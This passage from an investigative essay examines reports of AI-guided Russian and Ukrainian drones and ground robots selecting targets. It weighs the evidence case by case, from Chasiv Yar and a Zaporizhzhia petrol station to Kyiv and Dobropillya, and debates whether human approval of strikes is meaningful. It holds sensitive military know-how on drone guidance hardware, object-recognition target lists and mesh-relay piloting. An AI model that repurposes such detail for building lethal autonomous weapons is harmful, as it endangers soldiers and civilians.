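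Russia uses comparable technology, although outsiders know it mostly from wreckage and video. Footage of the Lancet, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone, has shown an automatic target lock on the operator's screen since late 2023. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that examines captured weapons, has found AI-enhanced features in downed Russian drones, according to Chivers. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that AI had been partly built into the strike drones attacking Ukrainian cities by about March 2025. Beskrestnov, the electronic-warfare specialist, examined one intercepted AI drone and told BBC Ukraine that the technology was "our future threat", according to Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*. These accounts include no Russian counterparts to Lipa and Bober who could explain who picks the targets.

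Interceptor drones use terminal guidance to hit other drones. Ukraine's defence ministry says it has technology to automate up to 95% of an interception, with the operator only designating the target, according to 24 Канал. The P1-SUN Long, a Ukrainian AI interceptor, also attacks after an operator confirms. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) reports that American officials are assessing a newer Bumblebee for the same job. Ukraine's Octopus may be an exception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes it as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. This seems to conflict with UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, which reports that ministry rules require a person to verify the target in the final stages. Octopus destroys drones with nobody aboard, so even if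 it is autonomous, it isn't evidence that autonomous weapons are killing people.

### The case that approval is a formality

Some critics think it matters little that a person picks the target. Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He argued that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but that it changes nothing when the operator disagrees and proves to be right.

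The last step of the argument is weak, at least as the outlet reports it. An operator who correctly refuses to strike a truck makes a great difference to the people in it. The argument works better as a point about incentives. If an operator holds back and the truck turns out to have carried shells, commanders can see the consequences, but a civilian who was spared rarely appears in any statistics. A crew also has little to gain by sparing a doubtful target when its one-way drone is nearly out of battery and will crash anyway. An unsure operator therefore has reasons to approve the strike, and a box on the screen that makes the identification look certain adds another.

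The Cipher Brief bases a similar argument on workload. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, or one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets and decide which to use ammunition on, but the article raises the question of when validation becomes "a fiction" because exhausted analysts approve recommendations they can't properly check. It says observers have already seen this in Gaza, but it cites no case in Ukraine.

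The 12,000 figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts detections rather than strikes, many analysts share the work, and software does the searching for them. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend looking for Russian positions and equipment in photographs and video, as InternetUA's *До 90% швидше* (2026) reports. Analysts could use that time to examine each target more carefully or to process more targets, and an army short of people will be tempted to process more. They have plenty of footage to search. Shaun Pinner, a former British soldier who served in Ukraine's marines, said in 24 Канал's *Война становится похожей на "Терминатора"* (2026) that drones watch a 100-kilometre zone of the front around the clock.

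Speed is the other pressure. At the start of the war, the time between detecting an object and attacking it could be about 20 minutes. Some stages now take less than two minutes and occasionally only seconds, according to a Financial Times report summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026). These times include sending data and getting a weapon into position, so they do not show how long anybody thinks before approving a strike. Passing on coordinates faster does not reduce human judgement, but the worry is that the army also cuts the time somebody used to spend double-checking the target.

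### What the person still decides

Plain terminal guidance doesn't recommend anything for operators to defer to. Underdog would have followed Janusz's own van as readily as the test car, because it doesn't assess whether an object should be attacked. The pilot has to find the object, decide what it is and put the cursor on it. Hoskins's argument therefore carries little weight for this kind of strike, however fast the drone flies afterwards.

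The critics' argument is much stronger against drones that suggest targets. The Bumblebee's green squares and the Hornet's on-screen prompts mark a target before the operator has formed an opinion about it. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), by Мартищенко, published by Radio Svoboda in October 2026, quotes soldiers on AI at the front. One was delighted with the software: "You might not even see the target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square on it. Though meant as praise, this supports the critics better than anything Hoskins said, because somebody who approves a square around a speck is trusting the software to have identified it.

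A careful operator can wait before approving the speck, or fly past and look again. At the Hornet's cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 30 to 36 seconds to cover a kilometre, and the picture gets clearer all the way. Whether operators take this extra time probably depends on their skill and on how many drones they have in the air. Serhii told Chivers that the first Bumblebees needed a professional pilot, but that now the drone "can fly with a newbie". A beginner will find it harder to tell when the green square is wrong, and somebody controlling several drones has less attention for each.

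The Ukrainian ministry replies to critics that technology finds and identifies targets, but a person always makes the final decision to strike. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, takes the same view in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. One of the Bumblebee's test pilots told Chivers that "we need to leave the final judgment to the human being". The ministry and the pilot have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are also describing something real. When a drone needs approval, the operator chooses which of several vehicles it attacks, or that it attacks none of them, and even a hurried choice affects who is killed.

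Relying on somebody else's identification of a target is not new either. A howitzer crew fires at coordinates it receives by radio, usually without seeing the target, and cannot call the shell back. Nobody calls the howitzer autonomous, because an observer somewhere looked at the target and reported it. If an operator approves squares without looking, however, there may be no such observer. People would still be responsible, but software alone would have identified the target.

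### How long operators take, and how often they refuse

The disagreement is partly about measurable facts, and there is a little evidence on how much time operators have. Chivers reports that a short-range attack drone often takes more than 20 minutes from launch to final approach at common distances. A pilot flying one drone at a time usually has that long to study the video and talk to colleagues. The Borysivka strike took longer. It followed a surveillance report and two failed attacks, and two men checked the building before one of them locked on, which is careful review by the standards of combat. But this strike may not be typical, because Khartia is among Ukraine's best-run brigades, a building doesn't move, and crews who let a reporter describe their work are unlikely to be the careless ones. Shorter decisions must be common against moving trucks, but the accounts of those attacks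 give only speeds and distances, not how long an operator took to decide.

There is even less evidence on how often people refuse. Neither Hoskins nor The Cipher Brief gives a figure, and neither do the pilots and officials who insist that a person decides. The Cipher Brief recommends that armies regularly audit how often people overrule or change the AI's output, and says that approval rates near 100% under heavy workload would be a warning sign.

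Some of the data probably exists. Several pilots told Chivers that Bumblebee's developers logged and analysed its combat flights to improve the software. If the logs record both the targets the software suggested on screen and the operator's choice, the developers could count how many suggestions operators ignored. The count would need careful interpretation, because an operator who passes over four trucks to hit a fifth has not refused the other four on legal or moral grounds. A high approval rate might also mean only that the software is good at finding trucks on a road that only the Russian army uses. It would be more revealing to count how often operators noticed when the software was wrong.

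Nobody has published such figures, so the critics have plausibly explained how approval could become meaningless but have not shown that it generally has in Ukraine. Their argument also does not make a Bumblebee an autonomous weapon under the definitions used in Washington and Geneva, which depend on whether a person selected the target, not on how well they did so. To support his claim, Knutov would need cases in which no person selected the target.

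In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer who works on drones in the Ukrainian National Guard's Azov corps says that units divide the roads behind Russian lines into sections and send drones there "in hunting mode". Intelligence officers supply priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo. The AI can recognise a target and attack it without the operator, which lets the corps launch several drones at once. The defence ministry has also announced that AI in such drones identifies targets during the final phase of flight, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

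TWZ asked whether a person was in the loop. The officer first said that a person "usually" takes the final decision, because the corps does not want to rely too much on AI, and then that its policy is for the operator alone to decide. The two statements differ, because "usually" allows exceptions. The officer's answer also seems to conflict with Rozouvan's source, who said that Perennial Autonomy does not support fully autonomous target selection. The officer was speaking of the company's Hornets together with a Ukrainian drone called Darts, so the capability may belong only to Darts, or the company and its customer may describe the same software differently. If the officer is right, a crew can send the same drone down the same road either to wait for approval or to attack without it, and only the unit's policy determines which.

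## Drones reported to have chosen their own targets

The Azov officer described what his corps's drones can do, but he didn't describe a particular attack in which one chose its own target. A few other reports describe such attacks. Almost all rely on Ukrainian testimony, some about Ukraine's own weapons and some about Russia's. The strongest physical evidence is a computer that foreign reporters photographed, and some reports include no physical evidence.

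### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The oldest case went unreported for two years, until New Scientist published an account from Kokhanovskyi, the drone developer, on 10 June 2026. He said a crew had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions with no video link to a pilot. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones went into a "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone's approval. Nobody watched the attacks, but piloted drones flew over the area afterwards and found a truck and a couple of dead soldiers.

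Small Wars Journal places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about the New Scientist article, dates it only to "two years ago". The two accounts are consistent, but neither gives an exact date or names the unit. The story came out in June 2026, but the test took place almost two years before Knutov made his claim.

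The only evidence is one developer's word. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and neither account mentions footage, wreckage or a flight log from the ten drones. Even an honest witness could be wrong about the result, because artillery, mines and ordinary FPVs were killing soldiers and wrecking trucks around Chasiv Yar throughout that summer. A body found afterwards doesn't show which weapon killed the soldier, so attributing the deaths to the drones would require pictures of the same ground from just before the launch. On the other hand, a developer inventing the story to advertise his work would probably have claimed that ten drones hit more than a truck and a couple of soldiers.

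If the account is true, people chose the area and the software chose the targets within it. The Oxford notice describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area", so the software would have had to find targets but not distinguish a rifleman from a medic or a man trying to surrender. Any protection for medics or surrendering soldiers would have depended on the crew's belief about who was in the area. This would be machine target selection under every official definition. The case fits Knutov's word "autonomous" better than the others do, but it is also one of the most poorly documented.

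Small Wars Journal says that this, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is debatable, because a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as autonomous, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not say that the drones had killed anyone.

### Ukraine's rule on human verification

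Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons of this kind. Small Wars Journal says the country "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception". This can't be literally true, because terminal guidance uses AI in that stage and the defence ministry promotes it. UNITED24 Media gives a version that makes more sense, in which software may steer the drone but a person has to verify the target.

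Two weeks after the New Scientist article, Tsvok, the head of the ministry's AI centre, explained the policy in less absolute terms. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), he said the most effective approach, "and the one we are currently pursuing", is for AI to make recommendations and a person to decide. But he said a gun turret that recognises objects "can operate autonomously" if the enemy is advancing from a known direction and it is certain that no friendly forces are in the area. His main worry was that civilians might be present.

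Tsvok was discussing a hypothetical turret, so his example doesn't show that Ukraine uses one this way. But his reasoning would cover the test near Chasiv Yar, where the crew presumably thought that only Russian soldiers were in front of them. He treats human approval as a precaution against hitting the wrong people, which an army can drop when it is confident that none are present. The verification rule, as UNITED24 Media describes it, has no such exception. CSIS found that Ukraine also has no official definition of an autonomous weapon, which leaves room for argument about what counts as verifying a target. An officer who has studied a stretch of road on video and declared everything on it hostile might say that he has verified his targets.

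According to Euromaidan Press, two anonymous sources told The Atlantic that Ukraine had planned to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut down Moscow's airports, and that the drones could identify targets despite jamming. An official in the president's office denied that the project existed. Even if it did, the sources described only a plan, and the drones may have been meant to find airport buildings that a planner had already picked.

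### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine on 6 July 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the three people killed as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to CSIS, the Molniya began as a garage project by civilian engineers and volunteers, and the state began mass-producing it after it proved effective at the front.

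The day after the strike, Beskrestnov told Radio NV that Russia had begun putting AI on ordinary Molniyas and was using them against Zaporizhzhia. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports that he said these drones have a range of 50 to 60 kilometres and carry no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation. He said they navigate by camera, then look for the target they need. He made these statements seven weeks before the case became international news, so he wasn't responding to the publicity.

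The New York Times published the full account in August. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They told him that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It stayed on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks". The drone failed to get round a building and hit a wall instead, and the blast killed three people nearby.

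Some of the investigators' findings are stronger evidence than others of who or what chose the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists most of these findings, including one about radio silence.

| Finding | Who vouches for it | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antennas on the drones | Ukrainian investigators | No pilot steered by radio | A pilot steering by cable, or a flight to fixed coordinates |
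| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian military | No video reached a pilot by radio | The same |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian investigators, reporters who photographed two, and Nvidia | The drone could recognise objects | The computer only handled navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone navigated by camera | No bearing on who chose the target |
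| Code listing types of object to attack | Ukrainian officials | Software looked for a type of target | Software looked for one object that a planner had picked |

Together, the first two findings make a human pilot very unlikely. An explosion can tear off an antenna, but some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed mostly intact. A pilot needs video to steer, and it has to travel by radio or cable. Fibre-optic drones also emit no radio signal, but investigators would probably have noticed a spool of cable, and a crew with clear live video would have little use for stored images of the terrain.

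The computer is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, described the module to Kramer as "the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, but could not confirm what it did. Nvidia is the only party outside Ukraine and the newspaper that has identified any of the evidence. The Insider mentions that Ukrainian military intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile in August.

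The Ukrainian study *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons"; Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) reports that a credit-card-sized board comparable to a Raspberry Pi 4 is enough to navigate by camera or follow an object that an operator has marked. Russia already puts such a module, called Susanin, on Molniyas and on jet-powered Gerans, its versions of the Shahed. Finding and classifying possible targets takes a more powerful computer, such as a Jetson Orin. A Molniya with a Jetson may therefore do more than navigate, but a Molniya without antennas may well contain only a Susanin and fly to a point that people have chosen. Investigators have to open each wreck to find out which computer it carried.

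The code is the most important evidence, and only Ukrainian officials have described it. They said that the computer was unencrypted and that they could see which types of target the drone had been trained to recognise, including propane tanks. If so, their evidence went beyond suspicious hardware, but the list of types doesn't show which one the drone was looking for on 6 July. The words "most likely" in Kramer's account suggest that the investigators inferred the target from the list and the location, and had no log of the drone's last seconds.

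It is also unclear which drone the readable computer came from. Kramer refers to the chip "in the Zaporizhzhia attack", but the drone that killed the three people exploded, and several others flew with it. Officials showed the reporters the remains of two AI-guided drones that had not detonated. Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. The investigators may have recovered its computer too. If they didn't, they are assuming, reasonably, that all the drones in the group carried the same equipment.

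### Did the software choose, or only aim?

Nobody disputes that people chose the petrol station, although the headline "guided entirely by AI" obscures this. It is harder to say whether a drone selects a target when it looks for a propane tank at a known petrol station.

Propane tanks don't move, so if the drone had navigated precisely enough, planners could have given it a tank's coordinates instead of a list of objects. Navigation by camera can be off by several metres, and a small warhead that misses by that much may not set off a tank. Software that recognises the tank corrects the error, as X-Drone's software does for Ukrainian long-range drones. On this view, the Molniya's software aimed at a target that people had already chosen, and the case is a Russian counterpart of what Ukrainian crews were doing in 2025.

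The other view is that the planners picked a place and a type of object, and left the drone to choose which object to hit. They may never have looked at the station's layout. If it had several tanks, the software would have had to pick one, and if a tanker lorry had been parked at the pumps, the software might have targeted that instead. Kramer's sources clearly understood the case this way. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told him that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, sounded more restrained, calling the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

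Whether the CCW group's exclusion for a "specific group of targets" applies depends on how the Russian unit prepared the flight, which only that unit knows. A planner who marked the tanks on a satellite image would have determined such a group, but one who typed in the station's position and the word for "propane tank" would not have.

The pattern of attacks is weak evidence that software chose the targets. Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, launching them in waves at petrol stations and military recruitment centres. At the stations, the drones attacked pumps as well as fuel tanks. Nobody has published a list of the impacts with the position of every pump and tank, which might show whether drones sent to the same station picked different objects.

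Whichever view is right, the software did not select the three people who died. They were near a wall that the drone hit by mistake, and a piloted drone can have the same accident. If the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, the deaths still count towards Knutov's claim. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone "determined targets on its own" and killed three civilians, which wrongly implies that the civilians were the targets.

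Bubynets was running away when the drone came down. A pilot might have seen her and turned the drone aside, though a pilot with orders to burn a petrol station might have continued the attack. Russian crews have attacked civilians with piloted FPVs throughout the war, so a pilot would not necessarily have saved anyone.

Ukrainian officials have reasons to publicise a Russian atrocity involving American chips, but their account includes details that a propagandist would have left out, such as the human choice of the station and the collision with the wall. The Russian side has not dismissed claims about the technology as slander either. *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026) ("Russia has long used such technology"), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reported in September that Ukraine had admitted falling behind in AI drones, and quoted experts who praised Russia's results. This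 isn't independent confirmation, because RT's main evidence for what the drones can do is an interview with Beskrestnov.

### The V2U and the "first documented case"

Bondar told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia strike would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Yet she wrote in her April 2026 CSIS paper that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Ukrainian media had reported in September 2025 that the V2U was attacking people by itself.

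The V2U first appeared in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). It has a 14-megapixel camera, a laser rangefinder, a Jetson computer and a digital map of the terrain. When jamming blocks satellite signals, it navigates by comparing the camera picture with the map. Frontliner reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025. The V2U is probably the Molniya's technical predecessor. Beskrestnov told NV that the AI on the new Molniyas looked very similar, and that the Russians had spent several years trying to train the software.

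CSIS based its judgement that the V2U was "likely" fully autonomous on more than the missing parts for operator control. The drones carried enough computing power to recognise objects, and Ukrainians had seen them fly through heavy jamming, pick targets and move in groups, apparently staying together by using markings visible to their cameras. This behaviour is weaker evidence than the hardware, because observers on the ground can't easily tell a pilot's choices from a program's.

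The hardware may also vary. The EurAsian Times says that the V2U can fly autonomously or under a pilot's control over LTE, the mobile phone network. A drone with a modem and a SIM card needs no military radio, and its pilot could be anywhere. The V2Us without communication parts cannot have been piloted this way, but others may have been. An attack by a V2U therefore doesn't show that software chose the target unless investigators examined that particular drone.

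There is much less evidence for the claim about attacks on people. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the drone attacked groups of people, including at markets. Software wrote the entry from six Ukrainian articles published between 23 and 27 September 2025. Three of their headlines name "Flash", Beskrestnov's nickname, so all six articles may well be based on one statement he made. The entry doesn't say which markets were attacked, when, or who was hurt. Its statement that an attack on people at a market "implies injury" is a guess by the software.

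If a V2U did single out shoppers, the case would be worse than Zaporizhzhia, because the people themselves would have been the target. But planners may have sent the drone to the market, as others later sent Molniyas to petrol stations, or its software may have been looking for vans. A pilot may also have controlled it through the phone network. According to RT, Beskrestnov has said that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the weapon in his hands. Software with that ability should have ignored a crowd of unarmed people, so if it attacked them, it either worked badly or had different instructions.

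Beskrestnov told an interviewer, in remarks that RT quotes at second hand, that most of the files on downed drones are encrypted, but that he could read the names of some objects the software knew. These included a tank, a car, a railway, a locomotive and Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian parcel company. His account supports that of the Zaporizhzhia investigators, who also described a list of objects. A parcel company's branches and vans appear to be civilian, so the list gives reason to doubt that autonomous weapons will be limited to targets that are military by nature.

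His other inferences are less certain. He noticed that the V2U's storage had grown from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes, and concluded that its AI models were growing too. But he also said that the drones use YOLOv5, a free object-recognition program several years old. Even the larger versions of YOLOv5 take up only a few hundred megabytes. The extra space more likely holds terrain images for navigation, or recorded video. Bigger maps would let the drone navigate over more of Ukraine but wouldn't improve its choice of targets.

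Beskrestnov also said that a crew could tell such a drone to find a railway, fly along it until it meets a train and attack the locomotive. Gwara Media's summary of the interview gives the example of a crew showing the drone what a warehouse looks like and telling it to attack the first one it sees. Such an attack would clearly be machine target selection, because nobody would know in advance which train or warehouse the drone would hit. But he offered these as illustrations and did not tie them to a particular strike. The attacks he did mention, by V2Us on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, resemble the one in Zaporizhzhia.

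Bondar's two statements can be reconciled. "Casualties" includes the wounded, while her remark to Kramer was about deaths. The Insider likewise writes that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests. A "documented" case also requires more evidence than a "likely" one: named victims, a date, a place and examined wreckage. The Zaporizhzhia case meets all four requirements, while the market case meets none. Her phrase also covers only civilians and Russian drones, so it excludes the soldiers near Chasiv Yar. Writers who shorten it to "the first killing by an autonomous weapon" change its meaning. An earlier death may have gone unrecognised because nobody examined the drone's computer.

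### Fedorov's account of tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, told the New York Times on 30 July that Ukraine has its own drone that chooses targets autonomously and has no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

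Fedorov had run the ministry for six months and would have known about such a programme, which makes him a better witness than an outside developer. He was also admitting something that is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position. But the president had just dismissed him, and he was defending his record as the champion of robot warfare. He told Kramer that if he moved to the private sector, he would like to work for a company developing a promising technology, and he gave this weapon as an example. That interest gave him some reason to make the weapon sound advanced.

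The interview gives no dates, number of flights or type of target, and no indication of whether the drones hit anything. No wreckage has surfaced, at least on the Ukrainian side, and Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths. "Chooses targets" could mean that the drone searches a district for any radar, or that it looks for one known radar at the end of a long flight. The word "strikes" implies that the drones carried warheads and that Ukraine aimed them at real Russian targets. They may have killed people, but there is no evidence of it.

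If Fedorov was right, Ukraine's rule on human verification either doesn't apply to tests or didn't stop this one. The ministry may see no conflict between his account and the rule, because a government can truthfully say it does not field a weapon while testing a few in combat. In a war, testing and fielding differ mostly in how many weapons are used, and both can kill soldiers.

Beskrestnov agrees with Fedorov on this point. In the interview that Gwara Media summarises, he said that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets earlier than Russia and has prototypes of AI-driven drones, but that Russia scaled the technology up much faster. He attributed the difference to cost, saying that Russia put the software on its cheapest drone and Ukraine has nothing comparable that is cheap enough.

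### The jet drones over Kyiv

The most recent possible cases are in Kyiv, which jet-powered Russian drones have been attacking in daylight since late summer 2026. On 3 December one hit the roof of a shopping centre in the residential district of Obolon and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats. vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б'є по Києву дронами* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says that Russia increasingly uses drones with AI target detection to strike the city, to get round Ukrainian jamming. If software chose the shopping centre as a target, that strike would be a deadlier case than the one in Zaporizhzhia.

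Beskrestnov told the Financial Times that when jamming affects such a drone, the standard program makes it keep looking for a target "as long as it has fuel", while another program makes it strike anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026) also reports Beskrestnov's warning that drones knocked off course now hit wherever they are.

The two programs provide very different evidence for Knutov's claim. A drone that loses its assigned target, keeps searching and then dives at something that matches a stored type has selected a new target, and nobody in Russia would know what it was going to hit. A drone that comes down on whatever lies below may be more dangerous to the people of Kyiv, but it doesn't select a target and is no more autonomous than a bomb that has missed. Witnesses on the street would struggle to tell the two apart.

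There is also good evidence that people fly some of these drones. On 29 September Russian forces released video of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv, filmed from the air and transmitted despite the city's jammers. Moroziuk (2026) explains in *Very difficult to defeat* that a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second drone circled almost three kilometres above, filming and relaying the signal. Each drone in such a group carries a mesh radio that passes data to the next, so a chain of drones can connect a pilot in Russia or behind the front to a drone over Kyiv. The pilot sees live video and can correct the course. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the drones "are now operating essentially like FPV".

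A drone can use both mesh radio and AI. A pilot may choose a building by video and leave the dive to software, as Ukrainian crews do with the Bumblebee, or the software may take over if the chain of relays breaks. According to Molfar and AIN, an army that wants to attack moving targets far behind the front needs either satellites or a mesh network so that a person can choose the targets, or drones that choose for themselves. They argue that Russia is deliberately moving towards drones that choose for themselves, and that it no longer needs better hardware or software to take the remaining step. In their view, even an error rate of 25% would not matter to an army that launches enough cheap drones.

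Vague wording in the reports makes it harder to tell how far Russia has got. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use "an autonomous guidance system". This may mean only that they navigate by camera, as the Susanin module does. She also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones aimed at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks that Russia is using the city as a test range, adjusting the drones' optical guidance and checking the results in videos that residents post online. Daylight makes the drones easier for defenders to see, but it suits a camera better than darkness. A human pilot steering by video also needs daylight, so the timing of the flights doesn't show that the drones guide themselves.

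If the wreckage of the drone that hit Obolon included a mesh radio, a pilot could have been flying it, while the lack of one would suggest stored coordinates or software, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia. Neither vlasti.net nor Kryzhanivska describes the wreckage.

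## Armed ground robots and who controls them

Most of the disputed weapons in this war fly, but Knutov's example was a ground robot, which he called the Marsianin-2. Searches in Russian, Ukrainian and English found no ground robot of that name. "Marsianin" is Russian for "Martian", and Martian-2 is the Russian nickname for the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks. *Weapons of Ukraine's Victory* (Svitlyk, 2026) uses both names for the same aircraft. Someone therefore seems to have mistaken the drone for a ground robot. It may have been Knutov, though a historian of air defence should know the difference, or the mistake may have arisen in the Swedish article or a summary of it.

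### The Martian that flies

Knutov may have picked up the rest of his claim from Russian news. In April 2026, a month before he spoke to Dagens PS, the state news agency TASS quoted Ivan Prikhodko, the mayor of Russian-occupied Horlivka, on new Ukrainian drones called "Martians". He said they no longer fly under an operator's guidance "but are controlled by artificial intelligence". Kyiv Post's *Russian Sources* reports his remarks and notes that they departed from the Kremlin's usual claim that Russian weapons are far superior.

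Prikhodko is an unreliable source on the drones' software, since he gave their cruising speed as up to 300 kilometres an hour, more than twice the Hornet's. The Russian war correspondent Sergey Kolyasnikov, discussing the mayor's statement the same week, was more careful and called control by AI "a theory". Russian forces later took apart a captured Hornet, but it lacked the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They could study its processors and cameras, but not learn which tasks the operator still performs.

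The Hornet's equipment suggests that its operator has a role in its missions. Shumlianskyi lists three ways for it to send video home, including a small Starlink satellite terminal and mesh radios. That would be a lot of trouble and weight to add to a single-use drone if the crew wanted video only to record hits. In Rozouvan's report on the Hornet's use, Janes describes its optical system as capable of "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The list omits target selection, which may or may not be deliberate.

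So the Marsianin-2 is almost certainly a weapon of which Barros, the Azov officer and the manufacturer's associates have already given conflicting descriptions, and it adds nothing to the evidence. If Knutov did mean a ground robot, the fairest test is to look at the armed ground robots Ukraine is known to use.

### Two houses north of Dobropillya

In July 2026 Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment released a video of two ground robots attacking a pair of houses. Gwara Media (2026) reported that all five Russian soldiers hiding there died. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes what is almost certainly the same assault, north of Dobropillya in the Donetsk region, where a five-man squad had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. Artem, who commands the regiment's drone battalion, gave the fullest account, which Kramarenko summarises in *The Ukrainian military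 has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*.

The regiment's officers planned the attack using intelligence about the Russian positions, so people had chosen the target before any robot moved. Operators sent in the two robots, each armed with a 12.7-millimetre Browning machine gun. Other crews flew quadcopters to watch the houses and direct the fire, and FPVs and heavy attack drones were also used in the attack. The Russians radioed their command that they were under machine-gun fire. According to Artem, the intercepted messages show that they did not realise the guns were mounted on robots.

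Artem says one Russian tried to take cover in a neighbouring building, where a heavy drone hit him, but does not explain how the drone found the man. The robots then returned undamaged. Ukraine used no infantry or artillery.

The robots carried the guns into range and sent back pictures, so soldiers didn't have to take the risk. The operators may have had some help with aiming, but nobody involved has described software that found the five men or decided to shoot them. The regiment made the video itself and is the only source for the number of dead. If it had wanted to impress people with its AI, it would very likely have mentioned such software.

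Noone opens by saying that the Russians "never heard the robots that killed them", and explains a few paragraphs later that drone operators were controlling the machines. A reader who stopped after the first line could believe something very like Knutov's claim.

### Russians who surrendered to robots

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had, for the first time in the full-scale war, captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. According to his account in Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026), the Russians surrendered without Ukrainian infantry taking part. He did not identify the position, and 404 Media found it unclear which of the 22,000 robot missions he mentioned had included the surrender.

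The most likely candidate is an attack on a dugout in the summer of 2025 by NC-13, the ground-robot strike unit of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. According to Deccan Herald, the robots looked like little green garden wagons and each carried 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. Operators drove them across a valley by remote control. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, then one robot rushed in and exploded while the others stayed nearby with their cameras on the position. A sheet of cardboard then appeared above the trench with a message saying the soldiers wanted to surrender.

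Washington Monthly (2026), whose reporter visited the unit, gives a slightly different account of the end. Operators watched on camera as the Russians left the dugout and stumbled along a dirt road, and a Ukrainian soldier approached once they were lying on the ground. The capture therefore had "almost no infantry support", which is still remarkable, though less clear-cut than the president's version.

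The cardboard sign matters more to Knutov's claim than the explosives do. The operators, who were watching on a screen, had at least one more loaded robot within reach and held it back because they could read the sign. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a stored picture of a soldier would need some way to recognise a surrender, and men under bombardment do not all surrender in the same way.

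Khartia's drone unit, Lava, has also cleared a Russian position near Kupiansk using only uncrewed systems. Some carried thermobaric charges, which UNITED24 Media says are for destroying fortifications and ammunition depots. But Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated a much larger assault of this kind that autumn.

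### Why the ground is harder than the air

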